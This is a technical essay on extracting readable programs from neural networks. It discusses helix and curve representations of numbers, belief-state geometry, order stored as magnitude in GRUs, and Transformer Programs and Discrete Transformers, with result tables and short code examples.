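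| Task | Actual hidden state | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | Best nine linear directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 6.65 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 4.77 |

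(The last column uses the nine directions in which the hidden states vary most, and "circles only" leaves out the linear term.)

The helix explains addition and subtraction well. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order does not, which shows that the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just any data. On three of the other tasks, the helix does worse than nine general-purpose directions, so the models probably store something else about numbers too.

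A lattice would fit the linear term of this representation, where the numbers are roughly evenly spaced, but no lattice fits the circles with 5, 10 and 100 positions. Projecting the states onto the lattice would give an integer variable with the right values. But leaving out the linear term lowers the effect on addition only from 7.21 to 6.83, so the integer would come from a component that addition hardly depends on.

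A codebook could give each number its own label. Addition would then be a table of 10,000 rows, which an analyst who knows which label belongs to which number would quickly reduce to `a + b`. That program adds correctly, so it fails to predict GPT-J's output on the nearly one in five sums that GPT-J gets wrong. A program that also predicted these errors would probably need the small deviations in angle that the labels discard.

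The geometric account is also incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the layers of GPT-J that turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b, but couldn't isolate how those layers do it. The helix for the sum also explained Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models. Earlier work attributed arithmetic in language models to many separate heuristics in individual neurons, and adding angles may be only one of several methods a model combines.

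### A count along a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a related code in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku when they studied how it breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it must work out how many characters the current line contains, compare that with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word fits.

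Averaging the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 produced 150 points along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. An intervention tested whether the model uses this curve by replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count. Changing only those six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line.

An analyst could easily miss the curve and conclude that the hidden states store an integer along a line, because a linear regression on them predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. But classifiers trained to identify the exact count had a typical error of 5 characters. If those errors are normally distributed, rounding to the nearest integer gives the right count only about 8% of the time, so an integer variable would be far more precise than the information in the hidden states.

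Gurnee and colleagues also found ten features (directions identified by a learned dictionary) that responded to overlapping ranges of character counts. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from 45 to 65. Weighted by their activation strengths, the ten features closely reconstructed the curve. If only neighboring features overlap, recording just whether each one is on or off distinguishes at most 19 stretches of about eight characters each. This is too coarse to determine reliably whether the next word fits in the main example, where the line has 42 characters and a limit of 50, and the word and its period need ten.

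The curve also makes the comparison with the line width possible. In a simplified version, put the count i and the width w on a circle, with an angle of θ per character. Rotating the count forward by five characters and taking the dot product with the width gives

$$\cos\big(\theta\,(w - i - 5)\big),$$

which is largest when five characters remain, whatever the width. If both numbers were stored on a line, their product would simply grow with each of them and would have no peak near the end of the line. In the actual model, attention heads rotate the two curves so that they line up at an offset. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

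All of this could be condensed to one line of code:

```
newline = width - count < len(next_word)
```

The discrete program summarizes the task well, which is probably what most readers want. But it leaves out the limited precision of the model's count, and it fails to predict what Gurnee and colleagues call visual illusions, which are character sequences that disrupt the counting heads and lead the model to misjudge the line's length. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that describing the model through separate features breaks the computation into many small pieces, so a description based on a curve, where one is available, can be both simpler and more accurate.

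### Probabilities in place of states

A network may have to predict a process whose state it can't observe. Even if the process has only two states, the best prediction depends on how likely each state is, and that probability can take infinitely many values.

Take a switch that is on or off and flips with probability 0.1 at each step. After each step a signal reports its position, correctly 80% of the time. If p is the probability that the switch was on before the step, it is on afterwards with probability r = 0.1 + 0.8p. When the signal then reports "on", the new value is

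$$p' = \frac{0.8\,r}{0.8\,r + 0.2\,(1-r)}.$$

The table starts from p = 0.5 and compares two histories.

| Signals so far | Belief that the switch is on | Chance that the next signal is "on" | Belief if the next signal is "off" | Chance of "on" after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one "on" | 0.80 | 64% | 0.42 | 46% |
| five "on" | 0.96 | 72% | 0.63 | 56% |

Both histories give the state "on" when rounded to one bit. After the same "off" signal, one moves to "off" and the other stays "on", so the lookup table contains conflicting transitions for the same state and input. If the analyst keeps only the more frequent transition, the program can no longer distinguish a weak belief from a strong one. Adding more codes makes the conflicts smaller but doesn't remove them.

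A lattice does not work any better. After one, two, three and four "on" signals, the belief is 0.80, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.96, and the steps keep shrinking as the belief approaches a limit. The algorithm would find smaller and smaller spacings, and the number of distinct states would grow with the length of the sequence.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such beliefs in trained transformers. One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can occur form a fractal. Shai et al. trained a transformer only to predict the next token, then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared in the map's output.

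Several controls support this. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted on 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every point to the center of the triangle. They tested whether the network represents these beliefs, but not whether it updates them by Bayes' rule. The processes had only three to five hidden states.

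On a network like this, a codebook would divide the triangle into cells. The cells would be useful labels for beliefs such as "probably state 1" or "unsure between 2 and 3". An analyst would be wrong to treat them as states of the underlying process, because the network represents what an observer should believe about the process's three states.

### Order stored as size

Elhage and colleagues described a way to pack two numbers between 0 and 1 into a single number, using the leading part for the first and the remainder for the second. They doubted that networks would use such schemes widely, because a network would have to unpack the numbers before computing with them, and gradient descent might have trouble learning how.

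*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás et al., 2024) reports a similar scheme in trained networks. The GRUs, a type of recurrent network, read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeated them in order. While reading, the smallest networks gradually closed the gates that admit new information, so a token's position determined the size of its contribution to the hidden state but did not change the direction.

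The hidden state is then roughly a sum of token vectors of decreasing size. The largest vector determines the first output token. The network takes that token as its next input and removes the token's vector from the sum, which leaves the second token's vector as the largest, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

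Suppose a hidden state stores a sequence of digits as a decimal, with each digit given a tenth of the weight of the one before, so that 3, 1, 2 becomes 3.12. A lattice with a spacing of 0.01 represents this state without error as k = 312, and as with the network that halves its state, this integer is the whole input history. If noise forces the analyst to use a spacing of 0.1, the third digit is lost. For random digits, the third one accounts for only 0.01% of the variance in the hidden state, so the reconstruction looks almost perfect even though the program gets most third digits wrong.

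A codebook with one code per token loses the order of the tokens. Suppose a hidden state represents "A then B" as $e_A + \tfrac{1}{2}e_B$ and "B then A" as $e_B + \tfrac{1}{2}e_A$. With two active codes, the codebook replaces both with $e_A + e_B$. Giving each sequence its own code would preserve the order, but it isn't practical because there are about 20 trillion sequences of nine tokens.

Csordás and colleagues tried three ways of changing one or more stored tokens. Two assumed that each token, or each pair of neighboring tokens, had its own linear subspace. The third added the difference between the new and old token vectors, scaled according to position. The table gives the share of trials in which the network then produced the intended sequence.

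| Hidden units | Task accuracy | Subspace per token | Subspace per pair | Scaled by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

An analyst who searched only for linear subspaces would find no stored tokens in the two smallest networks, although these networks repeat at least 95% of sequences perfectly. Ordinary probes, which tried to decode all positions at once, failed on the 64-unit networks for the same reason. Only probes that removed the tokens one by one succeeded. A natural program for such a network takes tokens from a queue in order, whereas nine separate variables suit the largest networks better.

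The last column needs some caution because scaling by position also works in the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each token. Success with that intervention alone therefore doesn't show that a network stores order as magnitude. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it works in the largest networks because they also close their gates in sequence, which the scaling can imitate.

Small networks probably differ from large ones because they need to save space. Representing thirty tokens in nine positions would take 270 distinguishable directions if each combination had its own, but a 64-unit network that encodes position as magnitude needs only 30. The scheme suits sequences that a network reads back in a fixed order, and the experiments cover only GRUs on one simple task. Language models also store many features in limited space, but it is not known whether they use a similar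 scheme.

### When the lost differences don't matter

Rounding always discards information, though much of it may be unnecessary. Merging hidden states that lead to the same outputs after every continuation, as training did in the parity network, makes the program easier to read without changing its outputs.

The current output isn't enough to identify such states. Shai and colleagues give the example of a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 knows that the random bit comes next. If the observer instead sees 1 then 0, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both histories predict 0 and 1 with equal probability, but after the first, the token after next is certainly 0, while after the second, if the next token is 0, the one after it must be 1. A program that merged the two histories into one state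 would therefore make wrong predictions one step later.

The choice of which layer to discretize can cause the same problem. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process that emits two random bits followed by their XOR. An observer of this process can have 36 different beliefs, so a finite code is possible in principle. No single layer represented all of them well, but the activations of all layers combined did. In the combined activations, distances between beliefs matched the correct geometry with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The final layer can drop differences that matter only for later tokens, so clusters found there may merge beliefs that the program has to distinguish.

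To test a code, an analyst can take pairs of hidden states that share a code but lie far apart, run the network from each state on the same continuations, and compare the outputs at every later step. The comparison should use probabilities where the network produces them. In the switch example, both histories make "on" the more likely next signal, so comparing only the top predictions would miss a difference of eight percentage points.

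| Representation | Rounding does little harm if | Where to look for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping bits | states that share a point never need different answers | inputs that turn many bits on at once |
| Circles and curves | only the number matters, not the network's errors | inputs the network gets wrong, and borderline comparisons |
| Probabilities | differences fade and small errors are acceptable | probabilities several steps later |
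| Order stored as size | later outputs need only the largest contributions | the last positions in the sequence |

Many uses don't require exact equality. In the switch example, the possibility of a flip shrinks the gap between any two beliefs by at least a fifth at each step, measured on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)). Beliefs stay between about −3.3 and 3.3 on that scale, so 67 codes spaced 0.1 apart cover the range. Each rounding adds an error of at most 0.05. Because old errors shrink, the total never exceeds 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, which changes the belief by at most about six percentage points. Spacing the codes more finely reduces this error, so a finite machine can approximate this continuous process as closely as the analyst likes. This guarantee doesn't hold for a chaotic network like Kolen's, because small differences grow.

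Even harmless rounding can make the program longer. The 67-code machine needs a table of 134 rows, while the original update is one short formula in real numbers. Code can be readable without rounding the values. Zhang and colleagues constrain each module of their transformer to read a discrete selection of variables, but let those variables take any real value. On five tasks with continuous values, including a moving average and a damped oscillator, the extracted programs had typical errors between 0.0000004 and 0.009. But on the magnetic-field task, which MIPS had also failed, the extracted program was right only 2% of the time.

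## What to do when the states do not quantize

When a network's hidden states do not fit bits, a lattice or a codebook, the analyst has four options, only two of which leave the network unchanged.

| Option | Leaves the network unchanged | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with a mild penalty | no | the new network may compute differently |
| Build a network that has to be discrete | no | harder training, often lower accuracy |
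| Keep some variables as real numbers | yes | no finite table to check |
| Report a partial program with its error | yes | part of the computation stays unexplained |

Inserting a bottleneck into a trained network falls between the first two, because the fine-tuning that follows changes the network too.

### Retraining with a penalty

The simplest remedy is the small L1 penalty that Michaud and colleagues sometimes found helpful. Unlike weight decay, this penalty depends on the choice of axes. Suppose a network stores two integers along perpendicular vectors of length 1. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the absolute values of their coordinates add up to 2. Rotating them by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), raises the sum to 2.83. The sum of squares is 2 in both cases, so weight decay penalizes both equally, while an L1 penalty pulls the vectors toward the axes.

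The penalty only straightens a lattice that the network already has. It doesn't make continuous states discrete, so a probability stored along one axis still takes infinitely many values. Other changes to training can affect whether states become discrete. In van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks, states merged only with enough data and small enough initial weights, so a network that still represents every input history as a separate state may need more examples. If the search selected too small a network, as probably happened on the most-frequent-number task, allowing a larger one might help.

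Retraining is suitable when the goal is a program for the task, but it may not explain how an existing network works, because the retrained network may solve the task in another way. The retrained network's program is therefore only a hypothesis about the original, and testing it would require interchange interventions on the original network.

### Transformers built as programs

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) takes the second option. In an ordinary transformer, every component adds its output to one shared vector, called the residual stream, which lets variables overlap. A Transformer Program gives each variable its own block of coordinates, with a 1 at the position of the current value and 0 elsewhere. A component selects each input with a vector that has a single 1, such as (0, 1, 0) for the second of three variables. It then appends its output to the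 stream as a new variable.

The components are equally restricted. One kind of attention head has a table that lists one matching key value for every query value, and copies a value from the nearest matching position. A second kind counts the matching positions. A feedforward block that reads two variables with eight values each is a lookup table with 64 rows.

One toy task shows how readable the result can be. The network reads alternating letters and numbers, such as a1b2b2a, and has to output the number that followed the current letter earlier, here 1. The first of the learned program's two heads copies the preceding token to each position, so every number is stored with the letter before it. The second finds a number whose copied letter matches the current one.

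The best Transformer Programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven harder tasks with sequences of up to 8 or 16 tokens. The best reached 75.7% when ranking tokens by frequency. With longer sequences and larger vocabularies, the programs fell further behind standard transformers, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame training, since for many tasks a person can write a Transformer Program that is always right.

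The learned programs are also less tidy than hand-written ones. A known solution for sorting needs two layers and one attention head, while the best learned model used three layers with eight heads each. A smaller sorting program, about 300 lines long, relies on rules of thumb. For example, one of its heads checks for a 1 at early positions and for a 4 at later ones, and raises the score of whichever it finds.

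Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to make the programs shorter and more accurate. They changed how training moves from soft to hard choices, let attention heads blend table-based matching with a continuous score, and added position information to the numerical heads. The frequency-ranking program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894, and its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.8%.

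Lai-Dang and colleagues' largest gain in accuracy is less certain because their baseline was unusually weak. On the "double histogram" task, which is to count the distinct tokens that occur as often as the current one, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 91.8%, but Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.4% for the original method. The new training schedule alone lowered frequency-ranking accuracy to 73.6%, although it shortened the program to 920 lines.

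### What goes wrong between soft and hard choices

The choices in these models start as mixtures, like the memory states of Hudák and colleagues, and training sharpens them by lowering a temperature. Later components may come to depend on the mixtures. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) gives an example from decimal addition. Partway through training, the soft model answered 90.5% of problems completely correctly, but the Python program extracted from the same checkpoint got only 14.2% right. Training to the end let the model adapt to more discrete choices, but raised the extracted program's accuracy only to 56.1%.

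They also re-implemented the 2025 changes for the frequency-ranking task, and their version scored below its baseline.

Accuracy per token had hidden some of the weakness of these programs. The table gives the best baseline results on three tasks.

| Task | Single tokens correct | Complete answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency ranking | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |

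Having the code makes mistakes easier to trace. In the histogram task, which asks how often each value occurs, one program was right on its whole test sample but returned six for an input of seven 4s. The code counted the 4s correctly, but seven wasn't among its possible outputs because no training example had required that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, and all five were then right on all 335,922 possible inputs. Being able to check every input like this is the main benefit of a small, fully discrete domain.

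The frequency-ranking programs were much harder to understand, with over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components each. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but one program returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second position and found that the program had counted the 4s correctly. Without that count, 3 scored 15.89 and 4 scored 15.80. Including the count lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 but the score for 4 by only 1.45, so the program chose 4. These weights are real numbers that training never discretized. The decision can therefore depend on a long sum of unexplained weights even when every variable has a clear value.

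### Discrete wiring with real values

Zhang and colleagues keep the separate variables but let each one take any real value. In their Discrete Transformer, only the choices of which variables a component reads and which position it copies from are discrete.

At each position, layer l has a list of numbers $h_l$, and each component appends its output $o_l$:

$$h_{l+1} = [\,h_l,\; o_l\,].$$

If two components output 3 and 4, the list gains both numbers. An ordinary transformer that added them in the same direction would keep only 7. To read its inputs u, a component uses a matrix of selection weights:

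$$u = S(W_{\text{read}}, \tau)\,h_l.$$

Suppose the list is (5, 2, 7). Early in training, a row of weights might be (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), which gives a blend of 6.1. By the end of training, the row should be (0, 0, 1), which gives exactly 7.

The function S turns scores into weights at temperature τ, which falls from 10 to 0.1 during training. S follows a schedule from Lai-Dang and colleagues that gradually replaces softmax with sparsemax, a similar function that can return exact zeros. The table adds sparsemax to the earlier example of two options with noisy scores of 2 and 1.

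| Temperature | Softmax | Sparsemax | Share of sparsemax in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.73, 0.27 | 1, 0 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.99995, 0.00005 | 1, 0 | 100% |

The temperature falls by a constant factor per step, so it reaches 1 halfway through training. Most of the second half of training therefore refines wiring that is already nearly fixed.

An attention head only copies information. It compares one selected number at the current position with one at each earlier position, accounts for the distance between the two positions, and copies a number unchanged from the single position it selects. Small feedforward blocks do the arithmetic, and each usually takes two numbers and returns one. The final output is a weighted sum of all the variables.

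Extraction follows the same division:

1. For each attention head, test whether it nearly always looks back a fixed distance, or picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window.
2. For each feedforward block, record its inputs and outputs and search for a formula with PySR, a symbolic regression program that evolves candidate formulas.
3. Start from the output, drop variables with very small weights, and replace each remaining variable with its definition until only the original inputs are left.

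Some heads matched neither pattern, but on this benchmark they had no real effect on the output. Other tasks need more patterns. To extract a program that averages all numbers so far, Zhang and colleagues kept soft attention in the averaging head and added "mean" as an operation.

### A parity program, line by line

The task of computing the parity of the last two bits shows what this method returns. Condensed, the extracted code is:

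```
V0 = x[t]
V1 = x[t-1]
V2 = x[t-1]
V3 = 3.57 * (V1 - 0.41) * (V0 - 0.41) - 0.61
y  = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*V0 + 0.10*V2 + 0.07*V1
```

Two heads learned to fetch the same previous bit, so V2 is redundant. Multiplying out the fourth line gives

$$V_3 \approx 3.57\,x_t x_{t-1} - 1.46\,(x_t + x_{t-1}) - 0.01.$$

Substituting this into the last line, and combining V1 and V2, gives

$$y \approx 0.99\,x_t + 0.99\,x_{t-1} - 2.00\,x_t x_{t-1} + 0.01.$$

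The small deviations arise because the printed code has only two decimals. The full program's typical error is about a millionth. Rounding the coefficients gives

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1},$$

which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

The formula is right, but the network probably doesn't multiply the bits. A feedforward block with ReLU units computes a piecewise linear function, which can't equal a product everywhere but only has to match it at the four combinations of two bits. The absolute difference of the bits gives the same results as the formula at those inputs, and so do countless other formulas. In the program for bitwise "and", PySR found a formula that divides by the second bit minus 0.52.

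For these tasks, real-valued variables make the program worse. An analyst who rounded the variables to bits would get a four-row truth table, and Boolean regression would return `a ^ b` or `a and b`. Keeping real numbers makes sense only where the recorded values spread out.

### Results and their limits

The Discrete Transformer's extracted programs scored as follows. The error is the root mean squared error before rounding.

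| Task | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of the 24 integer tasks | 1.00 | at most 0.004 |
| Binary addition | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Balanced parentheses | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Binary division by 3 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 0.02 | 10.6 |
| Exponential moving average | – | 0.0000004 |
| Damped oscillator | – | 0.0003 |
| Linear drop | – | 0.0005 |
| Quadratic drop | – | 0.0009 |
| Free-fall height | – | 0.009 |

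Two of the near misses are worse than their accuracies suggest. If accuracy for binary addition is measured per digit and errors are independent, only about 90% of ten-digit sums are completely right. For balanced parentheses, a program that answers "no" after every symbol would be right 94.5% of the time on uniformly random strings of ten parentheses, because few prefixes are balanced.

The failures happened in training. The networks' typical errors, calculated from their training losses, were 0.47 for division and 10.6 for the magnetic field, the same as the programs' errors. Extraction therefore seems to have reproduced networks that never learned their tasks. MIPS's benchmark included only tasks that its networks had learned perfectly, so its failures came from extraction instead.

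Zhang and colleagues describe their results as comparable to those of MIPS. They copied the MIPS scores from the 2024 paper instead of running MIPS again, and two of those scores have no visible source. Their table gives MIPS 1.00 on the maximum and the minimum of the last two numbers, but the 62 tasks in the 2024 table include only the running maximum and minimum, and MIPS solved neither. On the 22 integer tasks that appear in both tables, MIPS solved 19 and the Discrete Transformer solved 18, all of which MIPS also solved. The Discrete Transformer's clear advantage is on the five continuous tasks, which MIPS can't handle.

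Zhang and colleagues left the other 40 MIPS tasks out of the comparison, excluding tasks whose rules general symbolic operators can't express, such as palindrome detection. This removes one likely cause of failure in MIPS, a formula search without the right operations. But MIPS had solved 13 of the missing tasks, and at least one of them is hard for the Discrete Transformer. In a separate test on the parity of the last three bits, a small model with two-input blocks had an error of 0.47, little better than always answering one half, while blocks with three inputs solved the task. Two-input blocks could in principle solve it by computing the parity of two bits in the first layer and combining it with the third bit in the second, but training didn't find this solution, just as it missed a correct program with the Transformer Programs.

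The tasks that require memory also differ from the original ones. Zhang and colleagues present them as next-token prediction, in which the network can read earlier outputs. Its program for the running total adds the latest output to the next input:

```
total = previous_output + x
```

A recurrent network in MIPS had to carry the total in its hidden state, but here the network receives the total as an input, so its success on running parity and running totals is weak evidence about hidden memory. Binary addition is harder because the carry never appears in the output. If the network can read earlier digits, it can work out the carry from the two previous input bits and the previous output digit, as in the Dafny proof. The next digit then depends on five bits, which two-input blocks have to combine in stages. This may be why the task used the largest network in the benchmark and still fell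 short of 1.00.

### Whether the code explains anything else

One objection is that the code explains a network designed to be explained. Ordinary transformers add their variables together, mix information from many positions and use wide feedforward blocks. Zhang and colleagues accept that their architecture gives up expressive power for readability. They note that it may need more layers to combine information from many positions as sequences get longer, and they offer it as a controlled testbed for extraction.

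As a testbed, it has already produced something useful. In the spring task, the network normally learns

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t.$$

When Zhang and colleagues hid the last two outputs from it, the network learned

$$y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}.$$

Applying the first rule to $y_{t-1}$ and substituting the result gives the second rule, so both are correct. Similarly, a network without feedforward blocks found the larger of two numbers with an attention head that copies it, whereas the usual version compares the numbers with ReLU arithmetic.

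The same experiments strengthen the objection, because if a small change to the architecture determines which of two equivalent programs appears, the extracted program is poor evidence about what an ordinary transformer learns from the same data. A test would be to train an ordinary transformer on that data and use interchange interventions to look inside it for the extracted program's variables. Zhang and colleagues report no such test. The Discrete Transformer is therefore an option for someone who wants readable code and can choose the network, but it can't replace an analysis of a network already in use.

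A milder version of this criticism applies to MIPS, since it also trains its own networks and favors small ones. But it doesn't specify how the networks arrange their variables.

Spare capacity also makes the code longer, because several components learn the same operation. In a Discrete Transformer with four layers, each with four heads and four feedforward blocks, a light L1 penalty on the output weights cut the parity program from 85 lines to 42 and the spring program from 96 to 34, while errors stayed below 0.01. Here the penalty removes duplicate variables and doesn't need to align a lattice.

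### Rounding while the program runs

Rounding at every step keeps a counter from drifting, but it adds errors of its own to a variable that isn't really an integer.

Silva (2026) studied rounding of this kind in *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution*. His network imitates a simple processor. It reads instructions such as "add registers 1 and 2 and store the result in register 3", chooses one of eight fixed operations, and changes only the destination register. The registers hold vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, and one version of the network rounds each number to a multiple of 1/255 before storing it.

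With rounding, the network still chose the right operations in programs of 1,000 instructions. The stored values drifted from those of an exact reference processor, but the difference disappeared when the reference rounded its values the same way. An analyst could test extracted code similarly, by adding the program's rounding to the network and checking whether any disagreement remains.

This is only modest evidence that rounding is harmless. Each instruction specifies the operation to use, so rounding errors are unlikely to change the sequence of operations. The training also supervised every intermediate step. Silva says the system isn't a program synthesizer, and the work doesn't show how to find variables in a network that has none.

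### Reporting a partial program

Sometimes an analyst can explain one variable and not another. The placeholder that MIPS inserts after a failed formula search hides this, and it would be more informative to leave the unexplained part visible. For a network that keeps a count and something continuous that resembles a confidence level, the program might be:

```
n = n + x
q = network_q(q, n, x)    # no formula found
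y = n if q > 0.5 else 0
```

Here `network_q` runs the original network and returns only the second variable. This works only if the two variables occupy separate directions in the hidden state. The reader then knows exactly how the count works and where the explanation stops. The program can't be proved correct as a whole, but we can prove statements that hold regardless of q, such as that y is always either n or 0.

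An analyst could also replace `network_q` with a rough rule and report how often the resulting program disagrees with the network over complete runs, because small error rates per step compound. Listing the inputs on which the rule fails also helps, since random failures need a different repair from failures that occur whenever the count passes 12.

For language tasks, a reader may be able to follow only part of a program. Friedman and colleagues trained a Transformer Program to label names in news articles. It scored 76.1 on F1, which combines precision and recall, while a standard transformer scored 70.5. They describe such programs as collections of features that can each be read separately. One feature makes the label "location" more likely after words such as "at" and "In". A reader can check that rule and see its weight, but the final label depends on the summed weights of many features.
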